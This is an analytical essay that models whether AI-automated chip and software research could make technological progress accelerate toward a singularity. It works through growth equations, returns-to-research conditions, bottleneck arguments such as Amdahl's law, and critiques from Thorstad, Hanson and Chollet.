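The two exponential columns are identical because the constants and starting values are equal, even though the teams ignore each other in one case and neither could make any progress alone in the other. Someone who saw only the growth curve could not tell the cases apart, so a steady exponential trend in AI is no evidence that hardware and software engineering don't help each other.

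### How strong the help has to be

The mutual-help model assumes that doubling S doubles the growth rate of H. This is a very strong effect, since it means that software twice as efficient would let chip engineers make a year's progress in six months. A singularity doesn't require anything so strong. Suppose doubling one field raises the other's growth rate by only 7%, which corresponds to replacing S with S^0.1 in the equation for H, and H with H^0.1 in the equation for S:

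$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kHS^{0.1} \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = kSH^{0.1}$$

H and S still become infinite, but after 20 years instead of two. Moravec (2003) likewise found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that, for a single quantity, bringing the exponent p closer to 1 only delays the singularity.

The models are therefore less informative about AI than they might seem. If even a 7% effect makes progress infinite, the models predict a singularity mostly because they leave out whatever would slow progress down. If they included diminishing returns, a 7% effect might easily be too weak to matter.

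### What separation contributes

All four models have two teams, but growth is super-exponential in only two of them and reaches a singularity in only one. The difference depends on whether each team's work raises the other's growth rate. A singularity does not require two teams, and Solomonoff's model reached one with hardware alone. If a single team worked on everything and its growth rate rose in proportion to its own past progress, the equation would again be dA/dt = kA², with the same singularity after two years.

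Separation can still bring the singularity forward. If it reduces duplication enough to multiply both teams' growth rates by 1.41, k rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, and the mutual-help model reaches its singularity after 1.41 years instead of two. But if k stands for the growth rates of an industry that has already divided the work, it already includes this gain.

Having two things to improve can also matter more than having two teams. Moravec imagined that the power of each computer grows in proportion to the world's knowledge, and that computers produce new knowledge. This gives only exponential growth. If the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, their total power grows with the square of knowledge, and there is a singularity. Neither source of growth would be enough alone. Sandberg describes a similar economic model in which past innovations and capital both contribute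 to research, and together can cause explosive growth even when neither could alone. This is probably the best reason to think that improving both hardware and software could achieve something that improving software alone could not, but it would apply equally to one team that worked on both.

Relying on two fields also has a disadvantage. Suppose chips in the mutual-help model become ten times better and then stop improving, perhaps because each new generation takes a minimum time to manufacture. The growth rate of S is k times H, so it would stay at 5 a year. Software would still improve about 148-fold every year, but its growth would no longer be super-exponential.

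The case for specialisation is weaker for automated researchers than for human ones. A person needs years to become an expert in chip design and many more to become an expert in machine learning as well. Solomonoff noted that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but copying what it had learned to another would cost very little. If so, an AI developer could give every automated researcher both kinds of expertise.

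In an afterthought to the 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that it is better to have two experts "in the same head than two in the same room". Human scientists exchange ideas mostly through speech, which carries little information, and they have poor access to each other's unspoken concepts, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. A reader commenting on *Why AI may not foom* similarly predicts that a team of specialised AI systems would lose part of its advantage to communication overhead. Neither offers measurements. If they are right, keeping automated chip engineers and AI researchers apart would slow the exchange of ideas between the two fields, which is also why some companies design chips and software together.

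## Diminishing returns and the condition for acceleration

In the previous section's models, new ideas never get harder to find. In most fields they do, so help from another field raises the growth rate only if it outweighs the extra difficulty. Growth economists have a standard equation for this effect, and applying it to two fields gives a simple condition for acceleration.

### The growth equation

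Most recent models of automated AI research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With A for the level of a technology, which could be H or S, Ord writes it as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, the stepping-on-toes effect described earlier. The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect, the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is 2, the absolute amount shrinks too.

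Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

$$g = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The growth rate rises with the number of researchers and falls as technology advances. Tadepalli solves the equation and finds that A^β increases linearly with cumulative research, excluding duplicated work. A team of fixed size therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. If β is 0.5, for example, its technology eventually grows with the square of time.

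The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. If research effort keeps growing steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent on A once AI supplies the labour, which is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1, while λ/β is 1.2.

### Human researchers

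Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. The top of the fraction for g then grows at the rate λn and the bottom at βg. If βg is larger, ideas are getting harder faster than the workforce can make up for, and g falls. If βg is smaller, g rises. The growth rate settles where the two are equal:

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n = rn$$

With r at 0.6 and a workforce growing by 10% a year, efficiency grows by 6% a year in the long run. If this is true of both hardware and software, H × S grows at a steady rate of about 12% a year. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because research drives growth inside the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside it.

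Dividing the researchers differently doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 1 in both fields, and an industry with an even split moves to having 80% of its researchers in hardware. H is eventually about 33% higher than under the even split and S about 42% lower, so H × S is nearly a quarter lower, but H and S each still grow by 6% a year. Tools that make researchers more productive, such as faster computers for chip designers, can raise that rate, but estimates of r from past data already include their effect.

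Economic history gives the theory some support. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the theory implies the fastest long-run economic growth should be of the same order as the fastest population growth, around 3% a year, and that this matches the historical record. They still give some weight to rival accounts in which institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas.

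### When AI supplies the labour

Now let AI do all the research in both fields, with a constant budget for chips and a constant share of them working on each. AI labour is then proportional to H × S, as before, so the two growth rates become:

$$g_S = \frac{a\,(HS)^{\lambda_S}}{S^{\beta_S}} \qquad\qquad g_H = \frac{b\,(HS)^{\lambda_H}}{H^{\beta_H}}$$

The constants a and b include each field's share of the chips. A gain in either field now raises the numerators of both fractions but the denominator of only one.

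Suppose the AI workforce is growing by 10% a year. By the rule for human researchers, software growth would tend towards r_S times 10%, and hardware growth towards r_H times 10%. But the workforce is proportional to H × S, so its own growth rate is the sum of the two. If r_S and r_H add up to 1.2, a workforce growing at 10% leads to growth of 12%, which leads to growth of 14.4%, and so on. If they add up to 0.8, then 10% becomes 8% and later 6.4%. Progress accelerates if

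$$r_H + r_S > 1$$

The full equations give the same answer. Let G be the growth rate of H × S. Once the growth rates of the two fields are rising or falling in proportion to each other, G follows the rule

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = mG^2, \qquad m = \frac{r_H + r_S - 1}{1/\beta_H + 1/\beta_S}$$

If the r values add up to more than 1, m is positive and G becomes infinite after 1/(mG₀) years, where G₀ is the starting value of G. If they add up to exactly 1, G is constant. If they add up to less than 1, G falls towards zero, although H and S never stop improving. The date of the singularity depends on the r values, β, and how fast the two fields are growing at the start.

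### Two loops that are too weak alone

The table compares three arrangements for a case in which neither field could accelerate by itself. Both fields have r = 0.6, with λ = 0.6 and β = 1, and each starts with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. In the first arrangement, AI improves only software while chips stay the same. In the second, AI improves both, but each field's gains help only its own researchers. In the third, every gain in either field enlarges both workforces.

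| Year | Software only | H × S, separate loops | H × S, shared gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 165 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 51.5 | about 9,500 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 118.8 | about 9.8 million |
| 10 | 15.6 | 243 | infinite |

With separate loops, each field's growth rate falls from 50% a year to about 17% by the tenth year. With shared gains, it reaches 250% by the eighth. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by only about 1.5 in either field. A workforce that benefits from only one field's gains therefore grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research, while one that benefits from both grows about 2.3-fold, so the next doubling of cumulative research takes less time than the last.

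This is the best mathematical case for the idea that two fields can accelerate together when neither could alone. It holds only when both r values are below 1 and their sum is above 1. If r for hardware is well above 1, as some estimates suggest, progress in chips could accelerate without any progress in software, and software would only speed it up further. As in the earlier models, a single team working on both fields would get the same result.

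### Partial automation

People still do some of the research in both fields, so AI labour can't yet be substituted for L. Economists often handle this with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If f is the share of research tasks that AI performs, then

$$\text{effective labour} = (\text{human labour})^{1-f} \times (\text{AI labour})^{f}$$

When AI labour grows by 10%, effective labour grows by only about f times 10%. Each field's r therefore counts in proportion to its automated share, and the condition for acceleration becomes

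$$f_H r_H + f_S r_S > 1$$

If r is 0.6 in both fields, AI must perform more than 83% of the research in each for progress to accelerate. If software research is fully automated, AI must perform more than two-thirds of hardware research.

This condition assumes that the automated shares are constant. The number of human researchers can be constant or grow steadily, because steady growth raises the rate of progress without changing the threshold. If the automated share f rises, progress can speed up for a while even if the condition is never met, because AI takes over more of the work.

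The most questionable assumption is that the elasticity of substitution is 1, as it is in a Cobb–Douglas function. This elasticity measures how easily AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour. At a value of 1, if AI does 90% of the tasks and AI labour rises a millionfold, effective labour rises about 250,000-fold, even though the number of people doing the other 10% hasn't changed. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed number of people would put a ceiling on effective labour, however much AI labour was added.

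The same mathematics applies to the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the condition for acceleration from software alone when this computing power is fixed. If researchers can easily make do with less of it (an elasticity above 1), λ has to exceed β, as it would if experiments needed no computing power. At an elasticity of 1, only a fraction of λ counts toward exceeding β. Below 1, acceleration requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. If that were so, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

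*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the condition. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change that a 1% change in one quantity causes in the next. Growth accelerates if the sum of these products across all loops exceeds 1. In their rough calibration for software, growth accelerates only if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. The software loop doesn't include progress in chips, so these numbers do not rule out acceleration in hardware and software together.

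### Adding the rest of the economy

A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson and colleagues extends the condition to a whole economy. Their "innovation network" combines a technological loop between research sectors, like the one between H and S, with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

An earlier version of the model appears in slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* It has three research sectors, for software, hardware and general technology, and a fourth sector that produces goods. AI does some share of the labour in each. The amount of AI labour equals S times the quality of chips times their number, and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on new chips. Any rise in output therefore adds AI labour to all four sectors. Growth is explosive if

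$$\frac{f_A r_A}{\alpha} + f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1$$

Here f_A is the automated share of general research, r_A is the returns to that research, f_Y is the automated share of goods production, and α is the share of income that goes to labour. The first two terms come from the economic loop, and the last two are the two-field condition again.

If AI and robots produce all goods but do no research, f_Y is 1 and everything else in the formula is 0, so the total is exactly 1. Machines can then make more machines, and the economy grows at a steady, possibly very high rate without accelerating. This agrees with a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek, who find that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

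For the calibration, the slides take α as 0.6 and r as 0.32 for general technology, 5 for hardware, 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. With software rounded to 1, the condition is

$$0.5f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5f_H > 1$$

Hardware research has by far the largest weight. Automating slightly more than 20% of it would be enough for explosive growth even if people did everything else.

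These values also help explain the surprising result of the 2026 simulation, in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research contributes 1, which equals the threshold. The 5% elsewhere adds 0.25 through hardware research, 0.05 through production and 0.025 through general research, for a total of 1.325. If r for hardware were 1 instead of 5, the total would be 1.125, and if software were as hard to improve as Stockfish, the total would be 1.15. Growth would still be explosive with either change alone, but both together would reduce the total to 0.95, which is below the threshold.

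The result depends on the values of r, on the assumption that r stays constant as technology advances, and on how well AI can make up for the people who do the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

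A singularity, unlike acceleration alone, requires gains to feed back without a minimum delay. Ord proves that growth in discrete steps reaches infinity by a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If each feedback cycle took three months, only 24 cycles would fit in six years, and no finite gain per cycle would make A infinite. Growth could still be super-exponential. For example, the rule dA/dt = A², which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, gives roughly double-exponential growth when A improves in equal time steps.

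### How likely acceleration is

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use the sum of the r values to judge whether fully automated research would accelerate. The probabilities given earlier, about 50% for software alone and 75% for software with chip technology, are based on this reasoning. They put chip technology alone at 65%, and describe their work as a rough note.

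The 75% figure is lower than one might expect. The estimates of r are around 1 for software and about 4 for chips, and their sum is far above the threshold. Even if the two loops' outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one loop would be strong enough on its own is 82.5%. That excludes cases in which both are too weak alone but succeed together.

The lower figure makes sense because the same mistake could affect both estimates. If more intelligent AI turns out to be little better at research, perhaps because people are already close to limits that thinking cannot overcome, then both loops are weak, and a second field does not protect against the error. On these numbers, adding software to chips raises the probability of acceleration by only ten percentage points, while adding chips to software raises it by 25.

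Erdil and Besiroglu answer a broader question and are less confident. They think the odds are about even that widespread automation will happen and lead to economic growth of more than 30% a year by the end of the century. Their condition also involves a sum. The r for general technology plus the returns to capital, which includes AI workers, must exceed 1. If r is 0.32, the returns to capital need only exceed 0.68. The usual assumption is that they equal 1, because doubling every factory and worker should double output. But Erdil and Besiroglu warn that all such forecasts extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

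### Maxwell's tiers of difficulty

John Maxwell approached the same problem without r in *Why AI may not foom*. Maxwell imagines listing every possible improvement to an AI's software, starting with those that give the most performance for the least work, and dividing the list into tiers that each double the software's quality. An AI with software twice as good works twice as fast, so its doubling time stays the same if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before. Growth is slower than exponential if the work more than doubles from tier to tier, and super-exponential if it less than doubles.

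This condition is equivalent to r > 1. Maxwell assumes that AI can divide the search for improvements perfectly, so λ = 1. Each tier then takes 2^β times as much work as the last, which is less than double only when β < 1.

Maxwell mostly treated the AI's hardware as fixed, since careful planning could stop it from acquiring more. Progress in chips makes the test for acceleration easier to pass. If H and S improve at the same speed, the workforce quadruples every time software quality doubles, so the work can increase up to fourfold from tier to tier before growth slows. With λ at 1 and r at 0.6, each tier takes about 3.2 times as much work as the last. Growth would then slow if only software improved, but not if hardware improved at the same speed, provided that hardware has similar tiers.

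The case for steep tiers draws on the history of software. Maxwell cites a paper on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip. About three decades of compiler research, up to 2001, made typical programs run only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster. Improvements in database performance came largely from better chips. Maxwell suspects that Moore's law was an outlier because making transistors smaller does not require improving dozens of components at once. None of these examples is from AI, where software has recently improved much faster.

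Chalmers thought that a 10% gain in intelligence might well lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and Yudkowsky argued that evolution met no diminishing returns on the way to the human brain, which is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Maxwell replied that human intelligence may be the product of many factors, including the speed, density and connections of neurons and the brain's "software". Evolution could improve all of these, while an AI with fixed hardware can improve only its software. If that is right, the history of the brain is poor evidence about software alone, but it at least mildly supports the idea that progress in several components can compound.

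Maxwell also calculated how fast an AI would improve if it matched the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of their work. It would add one year of progress to the existing 80, which is growth of about 1.3% a year and a doubling time of around 58 years. This assumes that progress up to 2080 is linear, with each year of research adding the same amount. An AI that matched today's researchers would start with the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for algorithms.

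### Thorstad's objections

In a broader critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions whether self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim, so its supporters need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing its spending and workforce. Thorstad argues that replacing people with AI wouldn't solve this, because ideas get harder to find no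 matter who or what is looking for them.

Thorstad is right about that, and the two-field condition is consistent with it, because β stays the same when AI takes over the research and only L changes. Over those 43 years, transistors per chip doubled every two years, for a total of more than 21 doublings, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing the first total by the second gives an r of about 5, the value in the slides. If AI had done the research, with a workforce that grew in proportion to the improvement in chips, that workforce would have grown about three-million-fold, when the same progress required only an 18-fold increase. The best-known example of falling research productivity therefore still had returns high enough for acceleration.

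The calculation is somewhat too favourable to AI. Semiconductor research also needs laboratories and expensive machines, which more AI labour can't replace, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reduce the figure from 5 to 3 before making other adjustments. The calculation also relies on transistor counts, which aren't the same as computation per dollar. But r would have to be several times lower for the evidence from chips to support Thorstad's conclusion.

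Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI software. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They call the evidence limited and the model stylised.

Thorstad has a better argument against assuming that r will stay constant. If each cycle of improvement is even modestly harder than the last, the difficulty becomes very large over many cycles. An automated workforce also compounds, but it may not keep up once the easy ideas have been found. Thorstad thinks Chalmers overlooked this when he cited the computer pioneer Alan Turing as evidence that slightly better designers produce far better machines. Turing worked when the field was new and almost every idea was still available, so his example is weak evidence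 of what happens after decades of progress.

People who expect acceleration accept that it would end. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite the world's population as a case in which r was above 1 for most of history, because more people meant more ideas for producing food. Thorstad cites the same case as a warning, because population growth eventually slowed. The two sides disagree about how much progress would come before growth slowed. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could improve by another 12 orders of magnitude before it approached physical limits, and chip technology by another six. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide.

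Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. In a Cobb–Douglas model, automating nine-tenths of the tasks allows output to rise without limit. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because Thorstad assumes nothing can make up for the slow components. Research probably falls in between, since a team short of one input can often change its methods, but only up to a point. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue from bottlenecks and physical limits rarely say how much growth is possible before the limit. Thorstad does give a number, but a tenfold limit still allows a dramatic speed-up.

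Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistors per chip increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Felten saw that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings. The same pattern appears in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil.

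This weakens the argument that what Ord calls a labour explosion would lead to superhuman intelligence, but it does not affect the two-field condition, which describes the labour explosion itself. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, and the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere improved much more slowly.

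## Objections to the division of labour

Hardware and software engineering have been separate jobs for decades, and chip engineers have long designed each generation of chips on computers built with the previous generation. If specialisation and mutual help were enough to make progress accelerate without limit, the acceleration should already be visible. Instead, Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, estimated that computing power grew about 60% a year for several decades, doubling roughly every 18 months.

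### Better tools, same pace

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that smarter engineers need not make progress accelerate, and Brian Tomasik repeats the objection in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AI and suffering. Hanson wrote that computers and better communications had been making engineers "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because the engineers' design tasks got harder at the same time. He added that average IQ scores had risen for a century as people found better ways to teach and think, but at a steady rate.

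Yudkowsky (1998) replied on the same mailing list that these examples contained no positive feedback. Moore's law had improved chips and chip-design software, but not the brains of the people who used that software. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Challenge of Design Complexity*, answered that this turned intelligence into a "magic something else" that better schools, tools and knowledge had somehow never improved. He suggested that there might be no such thing to improve.

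Yudkowsky's claim was too strong, since design software did help engineers produce better chips. However, the reply to Hanson depends neither on that claim nor on magic. Computers took over part of the engineers' work, but better chips did not increase the number of people available to do the rest, so human labour remained the limiting input.

The growth equation shows how such a loop can run for decades without accelerating. Suppose computers do a fixed share f of chip research and improve at the same rate, g, as the chips inside them, while human research effort grows at the rate n. In the Cobb–Douglas model, effective effort grows at (1 − f)n + fg, and chips improve at r times that rate. Solving for g gives

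$$g = \frac{r(1-f)\,n}{1-fr}$$

If the design tools never got better, the growth rate would be r(1 − f)n. Feedback from better tools divides that rate by 1 − fr, which makes progress faster but keeps the growth rate constant as long as fr is below 1.

As a rough illustration, suppose that computers did 10% of chip research between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times in that period and human research effort about 4.2 times. Effective effort then doubled about 5.9 times, so r was about 3.6. Feedback would have made chips improve nearly 1.6 times as fast as with tools that never got better, yet fr would have been only 0.36. For progress to accelerate, computers would have needed to do more than about 27% of the research.

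The 10% figure is invented, but in this model any steady growth rate that depends on a growing human workforce implies that fr was below 1. A weak feedback loop should therefore produce steady growth, and such growth doesn't rule out acceleration once machines do more of the work. The growth also wasn't perfectly steady, since Nagy and colleagues found that doubling times shrank in all six of the long records they examined. Hanson is still right to put the burden of proof on those who predict acceleration. The reply to him succeeds only if AI can do the parts of an engineer's job that earlier tools didn't do.

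Tomasik suggests that closing the loop might disappoint because people now improve AI systems far less intelligent than themselves, and improving a system as intelligent as its designer is probably harder. Tomasik thinks the best counterargument is that digital researchers could do many years of work in one calendar year. Hanson expects faster minds to raise output once, without permanently raising its growth rate. That would be right for a fixed speed-up, but not if the researchers' speed kept improving along with H and S.

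None of this has much to do with specialisation, because a single team that designed both chips and software would have run short of the same people.

### The slowest part of the job

The idea that human labour held chip design back is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. Speeding up one part of a job can save only the time that part used to take. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

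$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 95 of them. If AI does that work 10 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days. At 100 times the speed it takes just under 6 days, and even at infinite speed it takes 5, so AI can speed up the project at most 20-fold. The limit is much tighter for narrow tools. In an example from *Why AI may not foom*, a programmer who spends 5% of the time looking through code would work only about 5% faster if that took no time.

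Whether research speed has a ceiling matters more for super-exponential growth than how high that ceiling is. If people always had to do the same 5% of the work, hardware and software research could become at most 20 times as fast. The growth rate would rise for a while, stop rising, and then fall as ideas became harder to find.

Amdahl's law applies within each team's research, where one slow step, such as testing a design, can delay an improvement when everything else is ready. It doesn't directly limit H × S, because each gain in software still multiplies effective compute in full even if chips stop improving.

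François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argued that even if one part of a system can improve itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Tomasik compares this to Liebig's law of the minimum, which holds that the scarcest resource determines growth, however plentiful the others are. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real and can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but thinks it usually doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system makes another the bottleneck.

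Chollet's main evidence comes from science, where he claims progress is linear even though researchers' tools keep improving. Physics arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. Chollet also claims that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky disputes the claim that bottlenecks make progress linear. He argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of running out of wheat in 1200. This is a good answer to that claim but a weaker argument for acceleration, because finding ways around shortages has in recent times only kept the economy's growth roughly exponential.

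Yudkowsky also guesses that progress might become 50 times as fast if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that making their computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. Under a strict reading of Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain would mean that thinking takes up 98% of the work, and a fivefold gain that computing takes up 80%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so both gains are possible only if researchers can change how they work when one input becomes plentiful. Yudkowsky assumes they can, and expects the faster thinkers to run smaller experiments that finish sooner.

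### Moving effort to the bottleneck

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this kind of adjustment can achieve. In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks for people and tasks for machines, and a single parameter sets how much a slow task holds up the rest. At one value of that parameter, the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law.

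About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. At the Amdahl value, if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would become 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, because the remaining human tasks account for two-thirds of the time. The laboratory could then spend its whole budget on people, which would give the human tasks 1.5 times as much money and speed them up by another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, the total speed-up falls to a factor of 1.44.

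The same reasoning applies to the 100-day project. Suppose 5% of the staff specialise in the 5% of the work that AI can't speed up. Once AI has taken over the rest, everyone else can join them. With 20 times as many people working on the bottleneck, the overall gain could be 400-fold instead of 20-fold. If λ is 0.5, so that 20 times as many people work only about 4.5 times as fast, the gain is about 90-fold.

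Bottlenecks affect any team, but they are somewhat worse for separate hardware and software teams because their members are specialised. An expert in training algorithms can't quickly fill in for a chip designer, whereas a broadly trained workforce could move to the bottleneck more easily.

Automating the bottleneck instead has a larger effect in Jones's model than making AI better at what it already does. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now perform, research could become at most four times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI has taken over roughly half of these tasks. If AI had taken over 60%, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach a tenfold acceleration. At 80%, they would need to become about ten times as productive.

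Jones has some evidence for using the Amdahl value. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the same parameter in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the estimate for the typical field was close to the Amdahl value. They studied how members of human teams combine, so the result may not carry over to people working with machines. Jones also gives an example that resembles Hanson's. A computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate.

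If Jones is right, partial automation can't sustain super-exponential growth. The Amdahl value corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which is low enough for the remaining human tasks to cap the pace of progress. Each halving of the share of tasks left to humans raises the cap fourfold, so the cap disappears only as that share approaches zero.

Jones expects AI's effect on the pace of research to vary by field. Extremely capable AI could speed up progress enormously in software design, where nearly all the tasks involve thinking. Fields that depend heavily on physical experiments would speed up much less. Chip research involves both thinking and physical experiments, so software could overcome its bottlenecks while factories still limited hardware progress.

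The people who manage AI systems could be another bottleneck. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes someone who benefits a great deal from starting to give work to three or four AI agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but few could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert also expects human managers to keep deciding which projects get expensive computing power, and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. The limit on human managers' attention would stop mattering if AI learned to choose and assign the tasks itself. Lambert thinks AI will soon run into the same difficulty, but gives no measurements.

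Neither team controls all the data that AI needs, especially data from specialised industries. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that such shortages would slow the process without stopping it. Skills that depend on industry data might lag far behind skill at AI research, which keeps the feedback loop going.

### The cost of working together

Slow tools and bottlenecks would hinder a single team too, but two teams also have to make their work fit together. Helena Miton of Stanford's business school points out that dividing mental work among many people keeps any one of them from being overloaded but makes coordination more important. Miton considers coordination a major constraint on how technical systems can evolve, and blames coordination failures for disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

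A team of 20 engineers contains 190 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other. Splitting it into a hardware team and a software team of 10 each leaves 45 pairs within each team, plus one more if a single person on each team handles all communication with the other. The total of 91 is less than half of 190, but separation achieves this only if most engineers can ignore the other team. If every chip engineer has to consult every software engineer, the total is 190 again.

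Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes an extreme example of poor coordination. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters leading them. Yudkowsky blames the slow exchange of ideas through human speech. However, chess is poorly suited to teamwork because a group has to agree on one move at a time, whereas engineers can divide a chip or a program into parts and work on them simultaneously.

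AI could reduce coordination costs. Jones notes that as human knowledge grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, while an AI system can combine knowledge from many fields. This makes coordination costs less likely to stop automated research from accelerating, but it also weakens the case for separate teams, as does Solomonoff's point about copying expertise.

### The hardware lottery

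Separate teams can also miss improvements that require changing hardware and software together. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and programming tools, not because they are better than the alternatives. Chip designers and AI researchers worked largely apart for decades, and AI researchers came to treat hardware as something to work around.

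Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Backpropagation, the standard method for training them, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice over the next 25 years. But computers then relied on central processing units (CPUs), which are good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, and moving the data to and from memory took CPUs too long. Researchers pointed out the need for parallel hardware in the early 1980s but got it only in the 2000s, when they began to use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games and films.

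In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. This gain is hard to credit to hardware or software alone, because it came from matching the software to the chip.

The hardware lottery provides evidence for both sides. Separation probably delayed neural networks by decades, but separate engineers also developed the GPU, and customers with no interest in AI paid for that work. Several groups tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Hooker reports that these projects suffered from a lack of shared software, the high cost of custom chips and too few buyers. A combined team would have faced the same costs, so separation only partly explains the hardware lottery.

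Co-design means developing the chip and its software together. The table uses invented numbers to show what co-design can add. It gives effective compute per dollar for two software methods on two chips, with today's combination set at 1.

| | Existing chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing method** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **New method** | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Adopting both the new method and the new chip would triple performance, but neither team has a reason to go first. The software team would reject the method because it halves performance on the existing chip, and the hardware team would reject the chip because it runs the existing method badly.

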